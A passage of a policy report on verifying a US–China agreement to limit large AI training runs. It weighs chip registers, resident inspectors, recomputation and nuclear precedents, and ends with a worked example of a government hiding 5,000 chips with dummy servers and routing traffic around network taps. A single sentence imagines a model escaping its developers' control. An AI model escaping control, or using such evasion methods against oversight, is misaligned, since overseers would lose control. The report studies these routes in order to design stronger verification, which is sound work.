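An AI secretariat could recover most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does, so governments would not have to pay for this from taxes. Spread over two million chips, the register and the resident inspectors would cost about $130 per chip a year. Recomputation would raise that to about $650, some of it in computing time that operators lose rather than in fees. For a chip that cost $50,000 to install, neither amount is likely to determine whether a company builds a data centre.

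But if the fees pass through the national treasury, a government can withhold them as it can its dues. The operator could instead prepay them into an account in a third country before it switches a site on. Five years of the register and the resident inspectors would cost $1.3 billion for the twenty sites, or 1.3 per cent of the cost of building them. A government that later stopped cooperating could still expel the inspectors, but it could not quietly cut off their funding.

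Alternatively, each government could pay for its own inspectors in the other's country. A government that stopped paying would then lose the ability to inspect its rival, while the rival's inspectors would carry on. This suits an agreement between two rich states that both want warning if the other breaks it. But other countries would have no inspectors and would have to trust what Washington and Beijing chose to tell them. China would also pay more than the United States at first, because it has hardly begun to develop the devices it would need to trust.

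A national register is less exposed to these disputes because each government funds its own. But a government could deliberately underfund its register. If the ministry had ten staff but needed 75, its records would fall months behind, and officials could blame any missing chips on the staff shortage. To guard against this, a treaty could set deadlines and error limits for the register and treat persistent failure to meet them as a breach, whatever the reason.

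### Few large sites or many small ones

The alternative to national accounts looked unaffordable in 1971, and for nuclear plants it still does. The IAEA would need 6,500 people to keep one post staffed day and night at each of 1,300 locations. At $300,000 each, they would cost almost $2 billion a year, ten times the agency's verification budget.

For twenty large data centres, by contrast, relying on the register alone would save only the $200 million for resident inspectors, because the parties need a register under every arrangement. That is 1 per cent of what the sites cost each year. Even if the inspectors cost three times as much, the saving would be a weak reason to accept a rival's account of sites that each cost billions of dollars. Recomputation, at $1 billion, is harder to judge because its price is so uncertain and nobody has shown that it would catch a determined cheat. Governments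 might reasonably pay to develop it and test whether it can be defeated before they pay to install it everywhere.

The old argument becomes stronger as the limit on training falls. Suppose a low limit brought in 2,000 more clusters of 500 H100s each. Each cluster costs $25 million to build, or $5 million a year. Resident inspectors, at the same $10 million a year per site, would cost twice as much as the cluster. Inspectors for all 2,000 clusters would cost $20 billion a year. Visiting each cluster twice a year would instead cost about €230 million a year, at the IAEA's average of €57,000 per activity.

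The draft treaty on superintelligence would avoid much of this expense by moving scattered chips into fewer, larger sites. Owners would have to pay for the move, and many would be universities and ordinary companies with no interest in training frontier models. If governments chose a low limit but left the chips where they are, they would have to rely on national registers and occasional visits for the small clusters, even if they kept permanent inspectors at the large ones.

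## Which arrangements would governments accept, above all the United States and China?

Permanent inspectors would add only about 1 per cent to the cost of large data centres, so the expense alone probably would not stop Washington or Beijing from admitting them, but other objections might. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions may hold up an agreement before technical limits do. Governments use "sovereignty" to mean at least four objections, and an arrangement that avoids one can raise another.

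### Inspectors, secrets, control and equal treatment

Some officials dislike having foreign inspectors in the country, whatever they might see. A national register needs few, perhaps the 30 auditors assumed in the cost estimate. Direct monitoring of twenty sites needs about 400, who would live nearby for years. Chips that report on their own use might eventually need fewer, but inspectors would first have to watch workers install security devices in every server.

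The United States and China already accept foreign inspectors in private industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international teams visit commercial chemical plants. But when the United States joined, Congress passed a law that allows the president to refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. The law also forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. Washington thus accepts inspections as long as it can refuse some of them, but the same terms would help a government that wanted to cheat avoid being caught.

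The exposure of secrets is harder to deal with, because one data centre may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. A rival could learn from a register how many chips a country has and, if the register included addresses, which buildings to bomb in a war. Resident monitors would learn more, including, according to Daley, how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its work. Network taps that pass on only hashes should hide most of this, and signed reports from chips could reveal just as little. But with Nvidia's present software, those reports go to an American company.

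A government may also fear foreign control over machines that its own companies have bought. A register gives foreigners no such control, and resident inspectors have little unless the treaty follows the superintelligence draft and requires operators to switch off chips that monitors cannot verify. Chips that need a foreign signature for their licences or updates are the worst case, because a government can expel inspectors in a day but might need years to replace its chips.

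Finally, identical rules can have unequal effects. American officials could compare China's register with Nvidia's sales records, while China would have no similar way to check on Alphabet or Amazon. The two sides could easily exchange equal numbers of resident inspectors, but the country with the better technology would have more to lose by hosting them. Reporting chips would be the most lopsided arrangement, since American companies design most of the advanced chips.

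Limits on training might also treat the two countries unequally. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. The reference agreement avoids this because both countries could still train models of any size, but it might put off the country in the lead. Daley points out that if a large lead in AI gave a lasting advantage, the country behind would welcome warning of its rival's progress, and the leader would have no reason to provide it.

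### Why reassurance can be dangerous

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states fail to limit weapons mainly because inspections expose secrets. A state could end its rival's fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, by letting the rival look everywhere, and inspectors cost far less than an arms race. States refuse because the rival would also learn military secrets. A team that checks a military base for banned missiles, for example, also learns how to attack the base.

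Monitoring under an agreement must therefore catch cheating often enough that cheating is not worthwhile. It must also reveal so little else that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned.

Coe and Vaynman express this in a mathematical model of bargaining between two states. Leaving out a small discount for delay, a state will not cheat in secret if:

chance of losing the deal × value of the deal ≥ chance of success × gain from success − cost of cheating

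Suppose the deal is worth 100 units to a government. A secretly trained model would be worth 400, and each month of trying to build one costs 5 and has a 10 per cent chance of success. The expected gain from a month of cheating is then 0.1 × 400 − 5 = 35. The government loses the deal if its rival catches it, and also if it succeeds, on the assumption that a state with a new weapon will reveal it to get a better bargain. If the monthly chance of detection is *p*, the government keeps its word when (0.1 + 0.9*p*) × 100 is at least 35, which requires *p* to be about 28 per cent or more. If the secret model were worth 800, *p* would have to be about 72 per cent, so governments will demand more monitoring if they expect AI to be more decisive.

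The assumption that a government would reveal its success fits missiles better than AI. A government might use a secretly trained model for years without telling anyone. It would then lose the deal only if its rival caught it beforehand, and the chance of detection required in the first example would rise from 28 to 39 per cent.

The need for security limits how much monitoring a government will accept. If China believed that any monitoring with more than a 20 per cent monthly chance of detection would expose its military computing, the two sides could not agree, because the United States would need at least 28 per cent. If engineers then built an instrument that revealed less about the military for the same chance of detection, and China's limit rose to 40 per cent, any level between 28 and 40 per cent would satisfy both governments.

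Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three sets of negotiations, which cover almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They failed to limit air forces, because nobody could reliably tell a civilian aircraft industry from a military one without inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how far its stocks of war material had run down. A government whose data centres work badly might likewise refuse inspectors solely to hide that weakness.

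After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors at presidential palaces and at the offices of the service that guarded Saddam Hussein. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. The US government took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles had a better outcome. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept Soviet visitors at their most sensitive plants. They settled for permanent monitoring at one factory, where a sensor could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet political leaders concluded that their armed forces opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

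A rival can see a large data centre being built but cannot tell from outside what it is computing. This suggests that the United States and China could most easily agree to limit the number or size of their data centres, since satellites would provide much of the evidence. The reference agreement is harder because it depends on what the chips compute.

### How a better monitor can make agreement harder

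Daley argues that better instruments can make the problem worse. Suppose that every chip sends the secretariat a signed total of its operations each hour. An AI system could combine these seemingly harmless totals with power readings, satellite pictures and job advertisements to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable its machines are. The inspected state also has to consider what a rival's future systems could learn from stored data.

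A government that fears its disclosures will be used for spying hands over less. Its rival then becomes less certain and asks for more access, which looks even more like spying. Better analysis of the disclosures can therefore increase the chance of catching a cheat while narrowing the range of terms both governments would accept.

Domestic opponents of a treaty can use the remaining uncertainty about verification to argue against it. Daley draws here on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Opponents of a ban on all nuclear tests argued that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a very large cavity. This was physically possible, but they assumed favourable rock, skilled construction and no other signs of the work. Somebody who wanted to stop an AI treaty could argue the same way about underwater data centres, because it is always possible to describe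 another way of cheating and demand an inspection to prevent it.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability". The monitoring equipment should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, so that it doesn't have to trust them to ignore the rest. Daley admits that nobody knows whether this could work against a determined state.

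The argument describes a possibility, and Daley offers no case in which it has happened with AI. The opposite has also happened in the past. The missile sensor of 1987 made agreement easier, and Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites with the success of the first talks on limiting strategic missiles. The difference seems to depend on how much an instrument reveals beyond what is being checked. A device that releases only a verdict, like the isolated checking computers in Cankaya's design, should alarm governments much less than a stream of detailed power readings. Unfortunately, the checking computers don't work yet, although power meters do.

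### Three inspections or seven

Governments can disagree about the number of inspections, as they did in 1963, when test-ban talks stalled over whether to allow three a year or seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the site of a suspicious tremor, and every visit would also have given them an opportunity to spy.

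Washington had once asked for about twenty inspections a year and gradually came down to seven. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, believed that American officials had hinted they would settle for about three, and he refused to go higher. The two sides had not agreed on procedures or treaty language either, but the gap between three and seven was the part everyone could understand.

The number of inspections may not have been the most important part. If instruments recorded 50 unexplained tremors in a year, seven inspections would cover 14 per cent of them, whereas three would cover 30 per cent if better seismometers cut the list to ten.

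AI negotiations could stall in the same way over visits to undeclared buildings. A president can defend an agreed number of visits at home more easily than a method for deciding which buildings are suspicious. But the method matters more, because it determines how many visits inspectors need. Washington and Beijing would do well to test it together before either announces a number.

### The safeguards that nuclear powers chose for themselves

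The United States and China never accepted the full system of nuclear safeguards that some people want to copy for AI. As nuclear-weapon states under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they have "voluntary offer" agreements instead. According to the British Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states made these offers to calm fears that inspections would put other countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage.

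Under such an agreement, according to the IAEA, the state tells the agency which facilities it is offering, and the agency selects the ones where it will apply safeguards. The American agreement, signed in 1977, excludes facilities with direct significance for national security, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The US government draws up the list of eligible facilities. It can later remove a facility, without advance notice in exceptional circumstances, and it can withdraw nuclear material from a plant under inspection.

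The IAEA selects very few Chinese and American nuclear facilities for inspection. Its report for 2019 listed three in China (a power reactor, a research reactor and an enrichment plant) and one in the United States, a storage site, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project. The agency's conclusion that nuclear material in these countries has stayed in peaceful use covers only material at the selected sites.

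A voluntary offer would be useless for the reference agreement. A government that could choose which data centres to offer would leave out any with a secret training run, without breaking any rule. The United States and China would therefore have to accept stricter verification for AI than they have ever accepted for uranium.

That does not prove that the United States and China would refuse AI inspections. The NPT lets both countries keep nuclear weapons, so full inspection of their civilian plants would have revealed little. The United States let Soviet inspectors live beside a plant in Utah when it got something valuable in return, a permanent inspection post at a Soviet missile factory. China has no comparable inspection treaty with a nuclear rival, and in July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms talks with the United States in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan. A dispute unrelated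 to AI could disrupt an AI inspectorate in the same way, and so could late payments, which have weakened the IAEA.

### What each government says it wants

The American government has said it opposes global governance of AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Kratsios supported talks with China in September 2026 but wrote that they "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". In November President Trump told a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

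These statements seem to rule out a world agency with its own inspectors. They leave more room for a two-member joint secretariat, since Washington could call that a bilateral deal. Vice President Vance has also described the problem that verification is supposed to solve. Asked about a pause in dangerous AI development, he said he did not know and wondered whether China would pause too (quoted in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*). Better evidence about China might answer that question, but it would not make Chinese inspectors welcome in the United States.

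The American government is more open to chips that report their location, provided the chips are abroad. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips to keep them out of countries of concern. It did not propose that American data centres report to China.

China's government supports international institutions much more warmly. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls for respect for national sovereignty and supports UN talks on a body to govern AI. In July 2025, Beijing proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a speech in which President Xi Jinping called for "a consensus-based global governance framework" and for technological monitoring and early warning.

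MIRI reads this as willingness to cooperate. That seems fair, but a consensus rule would also let China block any inspection it disliked, and supporting monitoring in a speech does not mean it would let foreigners attach instruments to its data centres.

Beijing's reaction to one American chip gives a better idea of where it would resist. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American export limits and said in mid-July 2025 that it would resume sales to China. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company over alleged security risks and told it to explain itself and supply documents. In its notice, the regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, as well as American experts who had reportedly said that Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely.

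Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or kill switches, and the regulator published no evidence of any. Beijing also had a commercial reason to frighten buyers away from Nvidia, since it wants them to buy from Huawei and other Chinese makers. Still, a hardware scheme under American control would confirm the regulator's complaint. Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign cloud companies is unlikely to reassure the regulator.

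Shared keys and open designs might overcome the objection in principle. But they would require the United States to accept Chinese signatures on the software of American chips, and no official US statement suggests that it would.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and AI was on the agenda each time. After the May summit in Beijing, China announced a government dialogue on AI as a formal result. Washington at first issued no matching statement, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* considered telling.

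The two sides also described the dialogue differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. The official Chinese announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope, but China's ambassador in Washington had spoken of a "race to the top" on safety. Keeping models away from non-state actors requires each government to control its own companies, but not to open its data centres to the other.

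At the September summit in Washington, the United States and China set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and agreed to create a channel for incidents. Stan notes that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. The channel would also rely on each government's own account of events. If a Chinese model escaped its developers' control, American officials would hear about it through the channel only if Chinese officials chose to tell them.

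Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi had reached a narrower understanding with President Biden in 2024 about human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

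None of these reported commitments includes a way to check it. The promise about military decisions would be especially hard to verify, because it concerns procedures inside command centres, which neither army would show to the other. A chip register would not help, since an autonomous weapon can run on very few chips.

The two governments were also still in dispute over the chips that a verification scheme would have to count. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chip exports just before the Shenzhen meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the big disputes that remain. As long as the United States uses information about China's chips to cut off their supply, China has a strong reason not to provide any. A promise not to use the register for export enforcement would help,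 but American officials would still know what they had read in it.

The summits have nevertheless given the two governments a regular forum, which they lacked a year earlier. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use this forum to prepare verification measures with China, but the forum's announced terms do not commit either side to do so.

### What researchers in both countries propose

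Researchers have gone further than their governments. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the United States and China can cooperate without building trust first, as the Cold War rivals began verification before they trusted each other. Dong argues that AI verification should likewise assume that states will try to evade it, and that it should be continuous, independent and jointly designed.

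Dong spends much of the essay complaining about American standards. Companies in the United States build the models, American institutions write most of the tests, and access to the strongest systems depends on political alliances. Dong writes that this evaluation system looks, from Beijing, inseparable from the companies' interests. But Dong also concedes that a Chinese safety pledge without outside checks would do little to reassure Washington.

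Dong's support for verification is welcome, but it does not extend to counting China's chips. Dong wants outsiders to test models for dangerous abilities and wants tamper-evident records of what a model did. A Chinese government could accept joint tests of finished models and still refuse a chip register, which would reveal how much computing power the country has and how it got it.

The closest thing to a common position is the paper by Shih and eleven colleagues, which the Safe AI Forum published five days after the Shenzhen summit. They start by turning broad goals into specific, checkable claims. For example, "this country develops AI responsibly" is too vague to verify, but "this site performed no training run above 10^26 operations in March" is specific enough to check.

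The paper describes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary, so the United States and China would not have to choose between them. It also calls for research on verification that both sides can trust. It concludes that some of the mechanisms are much more mature than others, and that finding practical arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing, and discussions with public authorities and industry.

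Joint research may require the least of the two governments. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, an international team that spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring system. The experts could find out what seismometers detected before politicians had to decide how much detection was enough. Two decades would be far too long for AI, and the group also worked within existing arms control institutions. Daley therefore suggests short rounds of testing, perhaps unofficial at first, in which engineers measure what a system detects and what information it leaks.

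Other American writers disagree about whether to attempt any of this. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks that the two could agree on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes without trusting each other. Salib wants Washington to threaten trade restrictions until Beijing accepts a mutual deal. Beijing might sign, but a government that signed under pressure would have more reason to cheat and to expel the inspectors once the pressure eased.

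Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose any arms control for AI. Another paper from their publisher, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), argues that counting and capping suits weapons but not AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over the industry behind it. The objection is strong against a treaty on AI in general but weaker against the reference agreement, which would cover only the largest training runs and cap nothing. But a senator who shared this view would see even a chip register as giving China valuable intelligence about U.S. industry.

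The two governments' statements and actions suggest that an exchange of national registers would be the easiest arrangement for them to accept. It would bring in few foreigners and give no country control over another's machines. Each side would still want exceptions, Beijing for smuggled chips and Washington for intelligence sites, and those exceptions could make the registers nearly worthless. Resident inspectors at civilian data centres look possible if their instruments are limited to checking one narrow fact, as the missile sensor was. Each government would almost certainly reject chips controlled by the other's keys.

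### Countries that host the chips

An agreement between two countries would not cover all the computing power that their companies use. Daley limits the example to the United States and China for simplicity, but says a real system would need cooperation from other states that host chips and cloud services. If a Chinese company rented 50,000 H100s in Malaysia, it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about two months. China could promise to declare that run, but inspectors would need Malaysia's permission to enter the data center.

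Malaysia would have the same objections as a great power but much less influence over the terms. Under the superintelligence draft, for example, it might have to admit inspectors who answered to two foreign governments, under rules it had not written. It might also worry that inspections would drive customers to a country that had refused to sign.

Such a government would object least to a national register, since its own ministry would keep the records, but a register might also be the least reliable option. Malaysia's figures for server exports to China are already far below China's figures for the same imports, and a small ministry would struggle to trace chips through layers of foreign owners. Chips with built-in reporting would demand less of the ministry, but a foreign manufacturer would control the evidence. Cloud companies in Malaysia will soon be in that position under Nvidia's new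 rule, whether or not their government approves.

Host countries have shown that they resent being sorted into classes. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that exempted 18 close partners from limits on advanced chips and capped imports for most other countries, including Poland, Switzerland and Singapore. Several governments protested, and the Trump administration dropped the rule in May before companies had to comply.

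When the NPT was being negotiated, Japan and West Germany objected to inspections that their American competitors would escape, and the United States responded by voluntarily offering to open civilian nuclear facilities to inspection. Countries that host large data centres might make a similar demand. Malaysia, for example, could insist that inspectors visit data centres in Texas and Inner Mongolia on the same terms as those in Johor, the state where most of its large sites are. The United States and China might find that demand harder to accept than the demands they make of each other.

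Smaller states could also help design the system. The Institute for Progress recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical means of verification. Britain, Japan and Singapore have such institutes, and other hosts might accept equipment these countries had tested more readily than equipment from either rival. Coe and Vaynman see a similar role for a third party, which could look at everything and tell the rivals only whether each had complied. But both rivals would have to believe that the third party was impartial and that the other side had no spies in it. After what happened to the inspection teams in Iraq, Beijing would have reason to doubt the second point.

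Access to chips is probably the best incentive for a host country. If the United States sold its best chips only to countries that accepted inspections, as Belfield proposed, Malaysia would have a strong reason to sign. But China would then have a reason to see the inspections as an extension of American export controls.

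## Can national accounts be used without being trusted?

Exchanging national registers would probably be the easiest arrangement for Washington and Beijing to accept, but registers are also the easiest evidence to falsify. The two governments could still exchange them and treat every entry as a claim to test. A financial auditor does this by starting with a company's own books and then checking the figures with its bank and customers. Two nuclear systems have done something similar for decades.

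### Companies that report past their own government

In the European Union, companies report their nuclear material directly to the European Commission, which runs Euratom's safeguards. Under rules from 2005, summarised in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2005/302*, every holder had to declare monthly what had entered and left its plant and take an inventory once a year. Commission inspectors check the declarations on site. For the IAEA's purposes, the Commission acts as the member states' state system of accounting and control, according to the UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Fact Sheet* (2018).

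A national ministry therefore can't secretly change the figures before they go abroad. To hide plutonium, a government would have to persuade the plant's operator to lie to the Commission and keep up the lie in front of its inspectors. The system began with about 140 installations in the 1960s and now covers around 700, along with more than 1,500 small holders.

Euratom's founders could agree to this because they were already building a common market and giving the same institutions power over trade. They were also allies and wanted American nuclear fuel and technology, which came with conditions. Members with nuclear weapons kept their military material outside the system. The Commission can also punish companies directly, and in serious cases can put them under outside management for up to four months.

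The United States and China have no shared institution like Euratom and are very unlikely to create one. Euratom is a better model for countries that host other people's chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests regional coalitions, for example in South-East Asia, that would coordinate inspections and verify local reports. A regional office with staff from several countries could check Malaysian data centres more thoroughly than a small ministry could, and Malaysian officials would have less power over it than over the ministry.

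The European Commission replaced the 2005 rules in 2025, after an evaluation found that technical change had made them gradually less effective. Chip designs change much faster than nuclear plants, so a compute register with fixed definitions would be out of date within a few years.

### Argentine inspectors in Brazil

Argentina and Brazil were rivals for much of the twentieth century, and both developed uranium enrichment outside international safeguards. In July 1991 they signed an agreement that set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country still keeps its own accounts, and inspectors from each country check the other's plants. NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, describes ABACC's mandate.

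*Three Decades of ABACC* (Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues, 2024), the agency's own account of its work, reports that ABACC can call on about 50 inspectors from each country, who are not permanent staff. In 2023 they made about 167 inspections and visits to 76 facilities, and the agency had 39 cameras in use. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2016* (2017), each country appoints two of the four members of the governing commission and six of the twelve professionals in the secretariat, and the top post changes hands every year.

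The IAEA also inspects and has to reach its own conclusions. A Brazilian official who falsified an account would therefore have to fool Argentine specialists, whose country would be the first to suffer from a Brazilian bomb, and then the IAEA.

In Argentina and Brazil, the political change came before the inspections. Both countries returned to civilian rule in the 1980s, and Presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney met at Puerto Iguazú in 1985. Over the next few years they visited each other's enrichment plants. Neither country had a nuclear weapon, and their programmes were of similar size. Both considered the NPT unfair to countries without nuclear weapons, and Argentina joined it only in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Inspection by a neighbour on equal terms was easier to defend at home than the treaty was.

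The United States and China are still rivals, and both already have the technology they would be checking. They also have no equivalent of the IAEA to check independently. The secretariat of ABACC, the Argentine-Brazilian nuclear inspection agency, refers unresolved anomalies to its governing commission, where two hostile governments with two votes each could block each other indefinitely. ABACC's equal staffing and alternating leadership would be easy to copy, but Argentina and Brazil had largely stopped fearing each other before they relied on these arrangements.

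ABACC's schedule would not suit data centres either. ABACC visits each facility about twice a year on average, and a large data centre can finish a forbidden training run between visits.

### Who else could write, inspect or host?

A joint register would apply Euratom's direct reporting to chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made an early proposal for an international registry to which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer. In a stricter version, a sale would be complete only when the manufacturer, the seller and the buyer had all sent the same serial number to the joint secretariat. If a buyer confirmed only 9,000 of 10,000 delivered chips, the secretariat would see the discrepancy before any site visit.

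A joint register works best when the chip's maker, seller and buyer answer to different governments, as when TSMC makes a chip in Taiwan, Nvidia sells it and a Chinese company buys it. If Huawei sells a Chinese-made chip to a Chinese cloud provider, Beijing could dictate all three entries. The register also stops being independent after delivery, because only the owner reports what happens to the chip next.

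Reciprocal inspection would help with that. American and Chinese inspectors could count chips at each other's sites, and each team would have a strong motive to find what was missing. Baker and colleagues note that the inspected side may find it easier to trust a third party to act in good faith and not steal secrets. But an international team might take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence that a large state can give its own inspectors. As a compromise, Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

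Third countries could act as verifiers as well as lend staff. *AI needs trust*, a September 2026 essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that countries without leading AI laboratories make better verifiers because they have none of their own to favour or to help with stolen methods. Australia hosts 21 facilities of the nuclear test-ban network, the third most of any country. The essay concedes that Beijing is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral. A mixed team, with some members acceptable to each side, might overcome that problem.

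The two countries could also operate some data centres together. The brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board proposes neutral sites that the parties build and guard jointly, for computations too sensitive to run in a rival's building. Baker and colleagues describe a small version for checking records. The verifying side supplies the chips, guards them and runs the tests. The inspected side controls the room, blocking radio signals, searching people for storage devices as they leave and limiting how much information goes out.

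A more ambitious plan would put the largest training runs in joint data centres. Neither government would then need the other's account of those runs, but each would have to keep its most valuable models in a building its rival helped to run. Either government could also cheat by training elsewhere, so inspectors would still need to look for hidden chips.

### Six layers

Baker and colleagues combine several kinds of evidence in six layers, so that a cheat who defeats one may still run into another:

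| Layer | Evidence | How the inspected government could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Chip features | Chips sign records of the jobs they run | Make a domestic manufacturer weaken the chips |
| Network taps | Devices examined by both sides record data passing between chips | Route some traffic around the taps |
| Physical sensors | Meters record power use, heat and electromagnetic signals | Keep a secret job within the margin of error |
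| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report breaches to the verifier | Watch and threaten employees |
| Interviews | Verifiers question employees | Coach them, or keep those who know the truth away |
| National intelligence | The rival's own spies, satellites and interception | Hide the work and tell very few people |

Verifiers must confirm that declared jobs are what the operator says they are, that those jobs obey the rules, that known chips ran no other jobs, and that no large hidden clusters exist. A fully developed layer would cover all four tasks, so Baker and colleagues regard the layers as largely independent backups for one another.

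A cheat can choose the violation that the system is least likely to detect, so the system is only as reliable as its weakest check. Suppose all the layers together have a 95 per cent chance of exposing a false job description, a 90 per cent chance of exposing undeclared work on known chips and a 40 per cent chance of exposing a hidden cluster. A rational cheat would build a hidden cluster, so the chance of detection would be 40 per cent, and adding sensors at declared sites would not raise it.

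A single government can also defeat several layers of verification at once. If it controls the chipmaker, it can make the chips' reports less reliable throughout the country. Its power over employees undermines both interviews and whistleblowing, and some employees could help it bypass the taps. If it moves chips to a secret building, it avoids both taps and sensors, which work only where they are installed.

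The layers based on taps and sensors need an additional safeguard to find hidden clusters. Baker and colleagues propose either tracking chips from factory to scrapyard or building servers that block forbidden work. Tracking the chips brings back the need for a register. National intelligence is the only layer the inspected government cannot switch off, although that government can still deceive the people who run it.

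The verification layers that rely on people make the technical ones harder to defeat. A government needs engineers to weaken a chip or reroute a cable, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 at OpenAI and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. The whistleblower programme they propose would let employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet verifiers regularly in person, so the government could not easily keep a worried engineer away from the verifiers. As AI systems take over more of the engineering, fewer people will know enough to report a breach.

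### Five thousand missing chips

Suppose a government truthfully declares a site with 100,000 H100s and must also declare any training run above 10^25 operations. It secretly moves 5,000 of the chips to another building and puts dummy servers in their place. It trains a model there for 60 days, then returns the chips. At the rate assumed throughout, 5,000 H100s take about 58 days to perform 10^25 operations, so the run just exceeds the threshold.

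| Step | Evidence from the state | Evidence from elsewhere | Would the breach surface? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Serial numbers and address | Manufacturer's and seller's records | No, because the declaration is true |
| Removal | A log showing that nothing left | Cameras and foreign inspectors at the gate | Probably, if they check what leaves |
| Inspection | A full list and full racks | Chips that inspectors test themselves | Almost certainly, if they come within the 60 days |
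| Work at the declared site | A list of jobs | Power meters, taps and reruns of sampled jobs | Perhaps, because 5,000 chips have gone silent |
| Secret training | Nothing | Satellites, suppliers, informants and intelligence | Probably not in time |
| Use of the model | A list of jobs | Reruns of sampled jobs | Probably, if much of the work runs on monitored chips |

The 5,000 chips would fill 625 servers, which would fit into about four lorries. Without a permanent watch at the gate, their removal could pass for routine maintenance.

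If 5 per cent of the chips were missing, the sampling rule used earlier would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of selecting at least one missing chip with a sample of only 60. But dummy machines, like those in the alleged Super Micro scheme, could fool inspectors who read the stickers without testing the hardware. Avellar and Grunewald also advise inspectors to confirm the identity of the people showing them round, because one defendant in that case allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

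Timing would be a bigger problem than sample size, because inspectors who counted the chips after they were back in their racks would find nothing wrong. If inspectors made two surprise visits a year on random days, the chance that at least one fell within the 60 days when the chips were missing would be only about 30 per cent. With an unpredictable visit every month, they would almost certainly discover the absence.

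At the declared site, a 5 per cent drop in power use would be too small to detect with a 10 per cent measurement error. Rerunning the declared jobs would not help either, because the remaining chips really did them. The taps would offer a better clue, because they would show that 5,000 chips had stopped exchanging data. The operator could say that those chips were broken, but that would be five times the 1 per cent assumed earlier to be offline for ordinary reasons, and inspectors could ask to test them.

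The secret building would draw about 5 megawatts, half the level at which satellite detection has worked reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, so the site would be hard to pick out even among known data centres. If 100 people knew its purpose, the chance that one of them told a foreign government during the 60 days would be less than 2 per cent at the leak rate assumed earlier. Someone might talk years later, but that would be too late to warn the other government.

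The government could instead leave the 5,000 chips in place and train on them there. It would have to disguise the training as permitted jobs, and recomputation would probably expose some of the false descriptions, if the method works against a determined cheat. If the government moves the chips, it escapes recomputation but has to get them past the gate and the count. Inspectors need both kinds of check, because either one alone would leave the government an easy way to cheat.

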